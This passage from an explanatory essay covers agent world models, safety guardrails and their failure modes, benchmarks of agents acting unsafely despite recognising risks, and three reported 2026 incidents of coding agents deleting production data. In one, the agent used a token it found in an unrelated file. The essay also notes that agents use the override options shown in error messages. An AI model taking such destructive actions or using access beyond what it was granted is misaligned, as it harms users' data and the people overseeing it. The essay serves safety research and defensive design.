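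Compulsory simulation lowered average success for every model, but part of the drop probably comes from the 15-turn limit on each attempt, which counted simulated turns as well as real ones. In the compulsory mode, GPT-4o-mini used about 12 of its 14 turns for simulation and only two for real actions, compared with nine real turns when it had no simulator. GPT-5 simulated less and used about seven turns for real actions. It solved 91% of FrozenLake levels in this mode, its best result on that game, but its success at navigation fell from 74% to 58%.

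Qian and colleagues estimate that agents also misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts, so the turn limit cannot explain everything. The researchers had GPT-4o compare attempts made with and without the simulator and label what had gone wrong. Its main label matched their own in 82% of the 60 cases they checked. On the agent tasks, common problems included repeating the same actions, planning repeatedly without making progress, and misreading the simulated result. Agents also tended to simulate only the option they already favoured instead of comparing several.

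The instructions may have contributed, because they described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", although it was exact on these tasks. An agent that discounted the output was therefore partly following its instructions. The models also had no training in using the simulator, whereas Agima used reinforcement learning to learn when a second simulated plan was worthwhile. Qian and colleagues propose similar training that would reward models for simulating at the right moments and penalize them for simulating too much.

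### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

Agents can also take actions that they would call dangerous if asked. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), language models consistently acknowledged the danger of a destructive command when asked about it, but they were worse at identifying such risks in recorded sessions and worse still at avoiding them. Even when agents could identify an action's risk, they passed an average of only 13.3% of the tests of whether they would avoid that action in the same situation. A system that added a separate verifier reduced risky actions by 55%.

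*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer and older models on 1,249 situations. Each situation was a recorded agent session, cut off at a point where the next action could do harm, and the model wrote the next thought and action. A panel of three language models then judged whether the thought recognised the risk and whether the action avoided it. Models most often acted unsafely by missing the risk and carrying out the request. They generally acted more safely when they recognised the risk, but recognition did not always prevent unsafe actions. In situations where fulfilling the request would cause harm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, still acted unsafely about half the time after spelling out the consequences.

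The leading models acted unsafely 5% to 7% of the time when there was a safe way to fulfil the request, and 27% to 40% of the time when there was none and they had to stop, ask or suggest something else. They seem better at choosing a safer way to do a task than at giving it up.

Models also acted unsafely more often when nobody could review an action before it took effect. Shang and colleagues changed one feature of a situation at a time and compared the responses. When they removed the opportunity for review, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. Of the six kinds of change that altered how much harm an action could do, this one led to the highest rate of unsafe actions.

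### Checks that forecast harm

Developers can take some of these decisions away from the agent by adding a *guardrail*, a program that reviews each action the agent proposes and can block it. Most guardrails evaluate an action based on the present situation, but a *predictive guardrail* first uses a world model to forecast the consequences. The agent then cannot skip the simulation or carry out a blocked action.

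Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafePred* that checks on the present action miss harm that appears later. They observed an agent that was setting up a Python project and tried to change the whole computer's Python version to get the code running. Other important software depended on the old version, and repairing the damage could mean reinstalling the system. An ordinary guardrail would probably allow the change because it looks like a harmless upgrade that fixes the immediate problem.

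SafePred, a guardrail by Chen and colleagues, uses a language model as its world model. For each proposed action, the model describes how the screen will change, and then how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it will create obstacles that the agent cannot undo. It compares these predictions with a list of safety rules and gives the action a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. The model predicts the distant consequences directly, without simulating the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable on screens that can change at any time.

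In tests of SafePred, GPT-4o operated the computer and Qwen3-Max made the forecasts. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules from 87% to 99%. On WASP, where attackers have planted instructions in the web pages the agent reads, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, a guardrail without forecasts, reached 93% on both. With SafePred, the agent also completed more tasks, rising from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63% to 98% on WASP, so it did not become safer merely by doing less. On OS-Harm, SafePred used almost twice as many tokens as the unguarded agent and took three times as long.

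The evidence on delayed harm is much more limited. It comes from 44 OS-Harm tasks, which Chen and colleagues selected for reasons such as the risk that a mistake could make later problems harder to detect or correct. The agent followed the rules on 41 of these tasks without a guardrail, on 41 with HarmonyGuard and on all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them on all 44 when given a general instruction to be safe, but then it completed only one task. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage. The figure matches the rate for OS-Harm as a whole and may be a copying error.

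When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term forecast, compliance on the 44 tasks fell back to 93%. This supports their explanation, but the difference is again about three tasks. They acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few examples of delayed or cumulative harm.

Judging even the present action is difficult. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) added hazards to ordinary desktop tasks without changing the user's request. In one task, the user wants to clear the YouTube history from a browser, and the agent should leave the other history alone. Without a guardrail, the agent completed all 45 tasks but did unnecessary damage in 17 of them. It did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something it should have kept.

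The researchers then added the guardrail that had done best in a separate test, where it classified 80% of single actions correctly. It used only the present state and the proposed action. It changed the outcome of three of the 45 tasks: one unsafe run became safe, one unsafe run stopped early, and one run that would have been safe stopped early. Safe completions stayed at 28, and unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan did not test a predictive guardrail, so their results do not show whether forecasts would have prevented more damage.

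### Optional and compulsory forecasts

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements to find out what forecasts contribute. In the first, agents received no forecasts. In the second, they could ask a world model about an action and then decide for themselves whether to take it. In the third, a guardrail modelled on SafePred checked proposed actions and sent any it blocked back to the agent for revision.

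One set of tests consisted of digital workflows, such as filing a report or handling a complaint. Agents lost points on a 100-point safety score for using tools, resources or information in ways the rules did not allow. A separate score measured how much of the task they completed:

| Agent | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, optional | Safety, compulsory | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, compulsory |
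|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Compulsory checks improved the safety score for all four models but clearly reduced completion for two of them. The smallest safety gain, 2.7 points for Gemini, could be partly chance, since the three results Zhao and colleagues report for the Qwen agent without forecasts differ by two points.

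Compulsory checks did not reliably help in the second set of tests, which used simulated household tasks. The share of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and slightly for the other two models.

Compulsory checks also required more computation. The average rose from 135,000 to 850,000 tokens per digital workflow (6.3 times as many) and from 45,000 to 141,000 per household task (3.2 times as many). Each check repeats the history and the rules for the world model, and a blocked action leads to another proposal and another check. *DreamGuard* (2026) also identifies the computation needed for each action as a weakness of guardrails that use a language model to look ahead.

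Optional forecasts used less computation but did little to improve safety. Agents asked for at least one forecast in 25% to 47% of the digital workflows and in 0% to 16% of the household tasks. After a forecast in a workflow, they changed their next proposal about 90% of the time, but the recorded rate at which they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one never exceeded 20%.

In some sessions, the forecast confirmed what the agent had already decided to do. One agent had prepared a compliance report and consulted the world model before filing it, because filing was irreversible. The model predicted zero risk. The agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule in that session. Consulting the model was sensible, but its prediction gave false reassurance.

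The same language model normally served as both agent and world model, which may explain why forecasts often added so little. In the ALFWorld experiments, too, a model's own simulations hardly improved its individual decisions. Agents can also foresee some harm without a separate forecast. For example, one agent with no external world model switched off an electric fan before cleaning it. But using a different model for the forecasts did not produce larger gains. The Qwen agent's safety score rose by 8.3 points when Qwen checked its own actions, compared with 2.7 when Gemini checked them and 3.7 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

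These results do not directly contradict SafePred's, because Zhao and colleagues used newer agents and different tasks, and their guardrail follows SafePred's general method but does not reproduce the whole system. SafePred's largest gain came on WASP, where the unguarded agent broke the rules in almost half of the tasks and so had more room to improve.

### How well forecasts detect distant risks

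Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately on recordings of completed tasks. A world model received the history up to some point and the next action, and predicted whether that action, or one up to five steps later, would break a rule. They tested seven models this way.

Many models had high overall accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time but useless as a guardrail. The more relevant measure is *recall*, the share of risky actions that the model detects.

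Several models detected far fewer risks when judging steps beyond the present action, even where their overall accuracy stayed about the same. They also became worse at identifying which rule the agent would break. However, Qwen-AgentWorld was fairly stable when it judged the distant step directly, and some results on household tasks improved again at later steps. Giving a model the full safety rules for a task often helped it detect risks but did not remove the problem.

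The test only partly measures delayed harm in SafePred's sense. To predict whether the agent will break a rule five steps later, the world model must also predict the agent's actions in between, and the later violation may have nothing to do with the present action. In the Python example, the harm follows from the action under review, so a model might correctly predict the danger of changing the system's Python version and still do badly on this test. But SafePred also has to warn about harm that depends on what the agent does next, and the test results are a reason for caution about those warnings.

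### What happens when the forecasts are wrong

If a guardrail improves safety because its forecasts are informative, damaging the forecasts should make the agent less safe. Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in five ways while keeping the required checks. One version replaced the explanation with unrelated sentences about folders and documents. The Qwen agent's safety score then rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

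The prediction may still have mattered, because the guardrail kept its original judgement of whether the action was risky and lost only the explanation, the numerical score and the advice. It could still block the same actions, but the agent no longer learned why, which made an acceptable alternative harder to find. Three of the other versions also kept the judgement but had damaged or missing text. The effect of such changes varied by model. Unrelated text also raised the safety score for GLM, but lowered it for Gemini.

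The most revealing version inverted the judgement itself. An action the model considered risky now counted as safe, and an action it considered safe counted as risky. In a further test, the guardrail received accurate information instead. It ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and checked what actually happened against the safety rules. Each cell gives the safety score followed by the completion score:

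| Feedback to the guardrail | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts or guardrail | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Ordinary forecasts | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

For all three models, inverted forecasts produced the highest safety scores of the four arrangements and by far the lowest completion scores. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless. If the original forecasts flag 5% of actions, the inverted ones flag the other 95%, and an agent that can hardly act has few chances to break a rule. A high safety score alone therefore doesn't show that a guardrail predicts harm accurately, because a guardrail that blocks almost everything can also score well. Under the decision rule,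 this guardrail fails because its false alarms prevent nearly everything the agent could have achieved.

Ordinary forecasts were clearly better than indiscriminate blocking. With them, the Qwen agent gained eight points in safety and lost about one point in completion. Inverted forecasts did not produce as good a trade-off.

The sandbox results show how much accurate predictions would help. They raised Gemini's safety by ten points over ordinary forecasts without reducing completion, so poor predictions had probably caused much of its problem. For Qwen and GLM, the sandbox made almost no difference to safety. All three agents still committed violations. A sandbox result covers one action and only the available safety checks, so an agent can still break a rule in a later step or in a way the checks don't cover.

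### A guard trained to use its forecasts

The guardrails in these experiments mostly relied on general language models that had not learned from experience which forecasts lead to good decisions. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model to summarise how the agent's session is likely to continue, then use that summary to judge whether the session is safe. Training rewarded summaries that matched what happened next and led to correct judgements.

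On three sets of tests, many of them involving attacks on the agent, unsafe outcomes averaged 43% without a guard, 14.9% with a version of this guard that had not learned to forecast, and 7.2% with the full version. Most of the improvement came from training a guard, but forecasting roughly halved the remaining unsafe outcomes. Forecasting also reduced false alarms. On the one set that included harmless tasks, the agent completed 68% of them with the forecasting guard, the same as with no guard, and 53% with the version that did not forecast.

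Xiong and colleagues also removed the summary just before the trained guard made its judgement, which raised unsafe outcomes to 12.3%. This comparison may overstate the value of the forecast, since the guard had learned to rely on one.

Warnings were much less reliable early in a session. Unsafe outcomes averaged 28% when the guard had only the first quarter of the session, compared with 17.5% when it had half and 12.1% when it had three-quarters. Some dangers depend on information that the agent encounters only later. If the irreversible action happens early, the guard has the least evidence for assessing it.

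Finally, the guard received a summary of what actually happened next, which no real guard could have. Unsafe outcomes fell only from 7.2% to 5.2%. Better forecasts could therefore have prevented little more than a quarter of the remaining harm, because the guard still misjudged some sessions even with an accurate account of what came next.

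## Dangers the world model does not contain

A guardrail can act only on harm that it forecasts. In several incidents reported in 2026, coding agents destroyed data because they were wrong about what a command would affect. A simulation based on the same mistake would have predicted that the command was safe.

### Three deletions in 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and customer records. It lost its live production database on 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI systems. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, a programming tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem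 with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the production data was gone nine seconds later.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the environments shared the volume. A language model can make up a plausible account of its reasons afterwards, but this account fits what the agent did.

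Crane and Railway disagree on some details. According to Crane, every Railway token gave full access, and deleting the volume also deleted the backups because Railway kept them inside it. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, although the choice was not obvious when creating a token. He also wrote that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies off-site. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware described the recovery as "apparently in full" in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).

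On 28 July, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The agent had run a command in Prisma, a database management tool, that is meant only to compare two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma wipes a disposable "shadow" database and then replays the recorded history of changes in it. The agent had given the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The site lost its users, its reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools, according to Antipov's Russian-language report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

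The shadow database is a kind of world model, a copy in which Prisma can try out changes safely. The agent gave the wrong address, so Prisma tried them out on a real database instead.

The evidence for the third incident is weaker, because it comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. In *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September, TechRadar reported a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's summary, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear in a second place. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The deletion also irreparably damaged the project's Git repository,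 which stored its file history. The summary does not mention any recovery of the files themselves.

In each case, the agent seems to have acted on a false belief and skipped a check that would have corrected it. A simulation of the April deletion would have assumed that the volume belonged only to staging and predicted the loss of some test data. In July, the agent either did not know that the command wipes the shadow database or did not notice that the address was the live one. It is unclear from the reports which mistake it made, but a simulation based on either would have predicted a harmless comparison. In September, a simulation would have predicted the loss of a test folder. Even a preview of the files might have looked normal, because the live files would have appeared under the test folder's path, although 48,000 files might have seemed too many.

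The checks were simple: find out which environments used the volume, compare two addresses, and see whether a Windows folder was a link. Each takes a few real steps, changes nothing, and gives the agent information its model lacked.

### Two doors

Sometimes an agent has no way to check which action is dangerous, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. Suppose a robot has to leave a room through one of two doors. One leads outside, and the other to a pit the robot can never climb out of. Nothing the robot has observed or learned distinguishes the doors, so its world model gives each a 50% chance of leading to the pit.

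The robot simulates going through each door 1,000 times. It falls into the pit in 487 rollouts through the left door and 512 through the right. The left door's slightly lower count comes only from the random numbers in the simulation. If the robot chooses the left door for that reason, its chance of falling is still one half.

To put this more formally, let *I* be all the information the robot has and *R* the results of its rollouts. The simulator produces *R* from *I* and from random numbers that have nothing to do with where the pit is. Therefore

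P(pit on the left | *I*, *R*) = P(pit on the left | *I*) = ½

This holds for any number of rollouts and any way of choosing between them. More rollouts bring the simulated share of falls closer to 50%, but this only measures the robot's own uncertainty more precisely.

Unlike an uncertain robot, a robot with a false belief may have no reason to hesitate or look for more information. If its model always puts the pit on the right, all 1,000 rollouts through the left door succeed, even if the belief is no better than a coin toss and the actual chance of falling is still one half.

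Computation does help when the robot has enough information to work out the answer but has not done so yet. Suppose the doors are numbered 2,039 and 2,047, and a sign says that the pit is behind the prime number. A little arithmetic shows that 2,047 is 23 × 89, so that door is safe.

A real observation can help where a rollout cannot, because its result depends on where the pit actually is. Suppose knocking on the doors identifies the pit correctly 80% of the time. Knocking once lowers the risk of falling from 50% to 20%. Knocking three times and going with the majority lowers it to about 10%, if the errors are independent. In the decision rule, *q* is zero for simulation in this room, so simulating is not worth any computation. Knocking once is worthwhile if the robot loses less by knocking than 30% of what it would lose in the pit.

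### Learning without resets

The robot could also learn where the pit is by walking through a door. If an experimenter then puts the robot back in the room, it can choose correctly after one attempt. Without a reset, half of all robots fall on the first attempt and can never use what they have learned.

The Sokoban agents of 2017 could learn from more than a million failures because the program gave them a new level each time. An agent without resets can learn only from experiences it survived, which can make the world look safer than it is. If each step carries a 0.3% risk of ruin, about one agent in 20 will survive 1,000 steps. That agent's records will contain no sign of danger, but its chance of surviving the next 1,000 steps will still be about 5%.

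Developers can let an agent make mistakes in a laboratory, but Plaut and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations in use. If mistakes in those situations can be permanent, developers can guarantee good results only if they give the agent some knowledge of the dangers in advance or let it ask for help.

### Exploring only where the agent can return

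Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let an agent explore only as long as it will probably be able to get back. They compare this to a beginner with a model helicopter, who first lifts it barely off the ground and then lands it again. Most exploration algorithms favour states the agent has seldom visited, and their guarantees rely on *ergodicity*, the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter, because it cannot return to its earlier states after a crash.

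Suppose someone may call the agent home at any moment. Moldovan and Abbeel define an exploration plan as δ-safe if the agent could then return with probability at least δ, averaged over all the environments it considers possible. The agent must use the same return plan in all of those environments. Knowing that one of two paths back is open is not enough if the agent can't tell which.

Combining the possible environments into one average model does not work either. For example, a gate on the way home might either always open or be permanently jammed, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, so an agent that tries ten times gets through 99.9% of the time. In reality, further attempts make no difference, and the agent is trapped half the time.

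Deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. For each state, their algorithm finds the best way home, with a penalty for moves whose results are uncertain. It then chooses the most informative exploration plan that meets the safety requirement. The penalty was about twice as large as necessary in practice, so the agent sometimes rejected safe moves.

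They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. It started with a rough satellite map and could measure nearby terrain more accurately. The table shows how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell, measured as entropy:

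| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than even the most cautious one. When Moldovan and Abbeel applied the 98% requirement to the average model instead, the rover did as badly as with no requirement. At the speeds in the table, 15,000 steps take about 24 hours of planning with the 98% requirement and about 7 hours without one.

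It helped that the rover could measure terrain before driving onto it. An agent that needs a 98% chance of return would never leave the room with two doors. It would also never make the irreversible pushes that some Sokoban levels require.

An agent can plan over several possible models on a computer too. Suppose it thinks there is a 2% chance that production uses the volume it wants to delete. If deleting the volume would save ten minutes, and losing the production data would mean losing 1,000 hours of work, the expected loss is 20 hours, so the agent should first find out who uses the volume. But this kind of planning needs a separate set of rollouts for each model, and it works only if one of the models includes the danger. Plaut and colleagues made a similar point in 2024 about Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to each possible world. These methods need a starting set that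 contains the true world or something close to it, and the calculations are often impractical. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, had assumed that the deletion was limited to staging.

### Small tests and learned estimates of reversibility

An agent can also explore in small steps and see what happens. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from places known to be safe and moves outward only where it can show that the next step is safe. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown quantity from nearby measurements and gives a margin of error. This takes more real steps than going straight to an unfamiliar place, and it works poorly where conditions change abruptly, as at the edge of a cliff. An action may also have no smaller version to try first, such as one that drops the robot into a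 pit.

On a computer, a small test could be renaming a folder before deleting it, or deleting one file and checking what else disappears. In September, deleting a single file through a link and then checking the live folder would have exposed the mistake with only that file lost. But the agent has to be right that the test itself is harmless. In July, the command that wiped the database was one people use to preview changes.

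An agent can learn from records which actions are hard to undo. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict which of two observations from the same session came first. An intact vase always comes before a broken one, but a player walking back and forth can produce the same two observations in either order. If the network is very confident about the order, an irreversible action probably separates the two observations. The method needs no human labels because the recordings already contain the order of events.

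Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the agent's chance of returning to its earlier state is at most twice the probability an ideal network would give to the reverse order. If that probability is 5%, the chance of return is at most 10%. But this limit applies only to the agent's current behaviour, and the agent may rarely take the actions that would lead back. Proving that no behaviour could undo an action is much harder. If the agent takes every available action at least 2% of the time, the probability of the reverse order would have to be below about 1.6 in a billion to prove that the action cannot be undone within five steps, and a trained network is unlikely to be that accurate.

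The estimates were still useful in simple environments. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested them on a task in which a player moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The player chose moves at random, and they blocked any move that the network rated too hard to reverse. With a suitable threshold, the player kept the pole up apparently indefinitely, in a version of the task limited to 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In another task, where stepping on grass permanently damages it, blocking moves in the same way let an agent learn to reach its goal without damaging any grass. In Sokoban, a penalty for moves that seemed irreversible helped an agent solve every level in a set of 1,000. The network's estimates were accurate there even though some reversible pushes take many moves to undo, at least 17 in one case.

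In the pole and grass tasks, the network learned from recordings of a random player, which dropped the pole after 20 steps on average and presumably walked on the grass. So the mistakes still had to happen, though in a place where they did no lasting harm. The network also has no basis for predicting the result of an action unlike any in the recordings.

The network can also misclassify a reversible move as irreversible because of an agent's habits. If an agent always visits one room before another, for example, the network may predict that it cannot go back. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by training on agents whose behaviour keeps changing and includes some randomness. They also note that a threshold that is too low misses irreversible actions, while one that is too high can stop the agent from learning its task. *Learning to Undo* adds that a single threshold rarely suits every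 state. It also points out that the method uses only observations close together in time, so it can miss a return that takes a long route.

Similar recordings could even have made the PocketOS deletion look safe. Developers often delete staging data and recreate it, so a network trained on their sessions might learn that deleting a volume is easy to undo.

### Asking a mentor

A person who knows a room can tell a robot which door is safe. In the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, an agent can ask a mentor for help at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do. The agent never finds out how risky an action was. It should avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking less and less often.

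To learn anything from an answer, the agent must be able to apply it to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*. Suppose the agent is in situation *x* and takes the action the mentor would take in situation *x*′. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step must then differ from the mentor's by at most

*L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

where *L* is a constant. (This *L* is unrelated to the loss in the decision rule.) Their 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray: a spot 3 mm across probably carries about the same cancer risk as one of 3.1 mm, if they are otherwise alike.

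Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough on its own. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, the possible situations form a line divided into many short sections. One of two actions is safe in each section, and the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. Each section is therefore like another pair of doors, but with lower stakes.

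Suppose the agent makes a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 sections but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and is wrong in about half of those. In the proof's construction, with *L* equal to 1, each wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of causing catastrophe. Over the million decisions, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000.

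The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor follows a rule from a class simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a list of possible rules and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's answers. At each step, it picks a rule and takes the action given by that rule if the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random from time to time to keep learning the rule. Learning the rule makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one.

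Under these assumptions, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the task gets longer, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets, and Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so an agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven counts as a failure.

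For a task of *T* steps in which *n* numbers describe each situation, the number of questions grows roughly as

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

Ignoring constant factors, this is about 32,000 questions in a million steps (3%) when *n* is 1, and about 530,000 (53%) when *n* is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm reduces the number of questions very little when *n* is large, and they say it is not ready for practical use. Describing a computer screen or a company's servers takes far more than ten numbers.

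They also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. This would have been difficult in April, because the commands for deleting a staging volume and a production volume may differ only in an identification code. An agent that compared their text would treat the situation as familiar and would not ask. A better description would show that the two commands are very different, but the agent would have to identify which volume was which to produce it.

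The mentor's knowledge also limits how much a mentor can help. If the mentor knows nothing about the doors, the robot's chance of falling remains one half. Crane writes that PocketOS had no idea its token could delete volumes. He would presumably have refused to let the agent delete a volume, but he could not have warned it that the token made this possible.

The robot in *When to Ask for Help* asks for help when a trained classifier judges that the robot is already in an irreversible state. This works when a person can put a dropped mug back on the table, but asking for help after deleting a database would not bring it back.

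### Other people's mistakes

Agents can also learn from others' accidents. If an earlier visitor has written "pit" on the left door, the robot only has to read it. Written warnings covered some of the dangers in the 2026 incidents. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Prisma had warned that using the same address for the main and shadow databases might delete all the data. Reading a manual takes little time and carries no risk. Recorded decisions could also help, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an agent starting with a set of them would have to ask far fewer questions. But a manual describes a product in general, so the agent could not have learned from it which of PocketOS's volumes held production data.

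An agent may also ignore a warning it has read. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, points out that error messages often include the option that overrides them, and an agent trying to finish its task will use it. Madden was writing for Prisma, which has removed both the reset command and the shadow database from its latest version. Each database now also carries a marker showing which version of the structure it has, and Prisma stops before changing anything if the marker is not the expected one. This can stop an agent that is connected to the wrong database, even if the agent believes it is the right one. Madden gives no figures for how much data these changes have saved, and he acknowledges that an agent with the database's password can still bypass Prisma and run any command.

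### Backups and delayed deletion

A backup protects against mistakes that nobody foresaw. The other remedies raise *q*, the share of harmful actions that the agent avoids, while a backup lowers *L*, the loss when the agent takes one. A backup therefore works even if the agent, its world model and its mentor are all wrong in the same way.

Backups take up storage, and restoring one loses whatever has changed since it was made. A deletion at a random moment loses half a day of work on average if a company backs up daily, and about six weeks if it backs up every three months. PocketOS's first restored backup was three months old, so until Railway recovered the rest, the company was missing every reservation made since then.

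The copies also need to be stored where the command that deletes the originals can't reach them. Keeping more backups on one volume doesn't help if an agent deletes the volume. In the September incident, the Git repository should have let the developer restore earlier versions of the files, but the same deletion destroyed its history. Readers on Reddit criticised the developer for not keeping a remote copy.

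Another option is to delay the deletion. Railway's website already waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted it at once. According to Abdelwahab, Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. The delay requires the provider to store unwanted data for two more days, and it helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

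Prisma plans a service that will test a change on a copy of the production database and can back up the real one immediately before applying the change. The copy is a much better world model than an agent's guess, because it contains the actual data. Copying a large database takes time, though, and a test on the copy will not reveal effects on other systems.

Restoring data also does not undo what happened while it was missing. PocketOS got its database back within three days of the deletion, but on the Saturday in between, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were.
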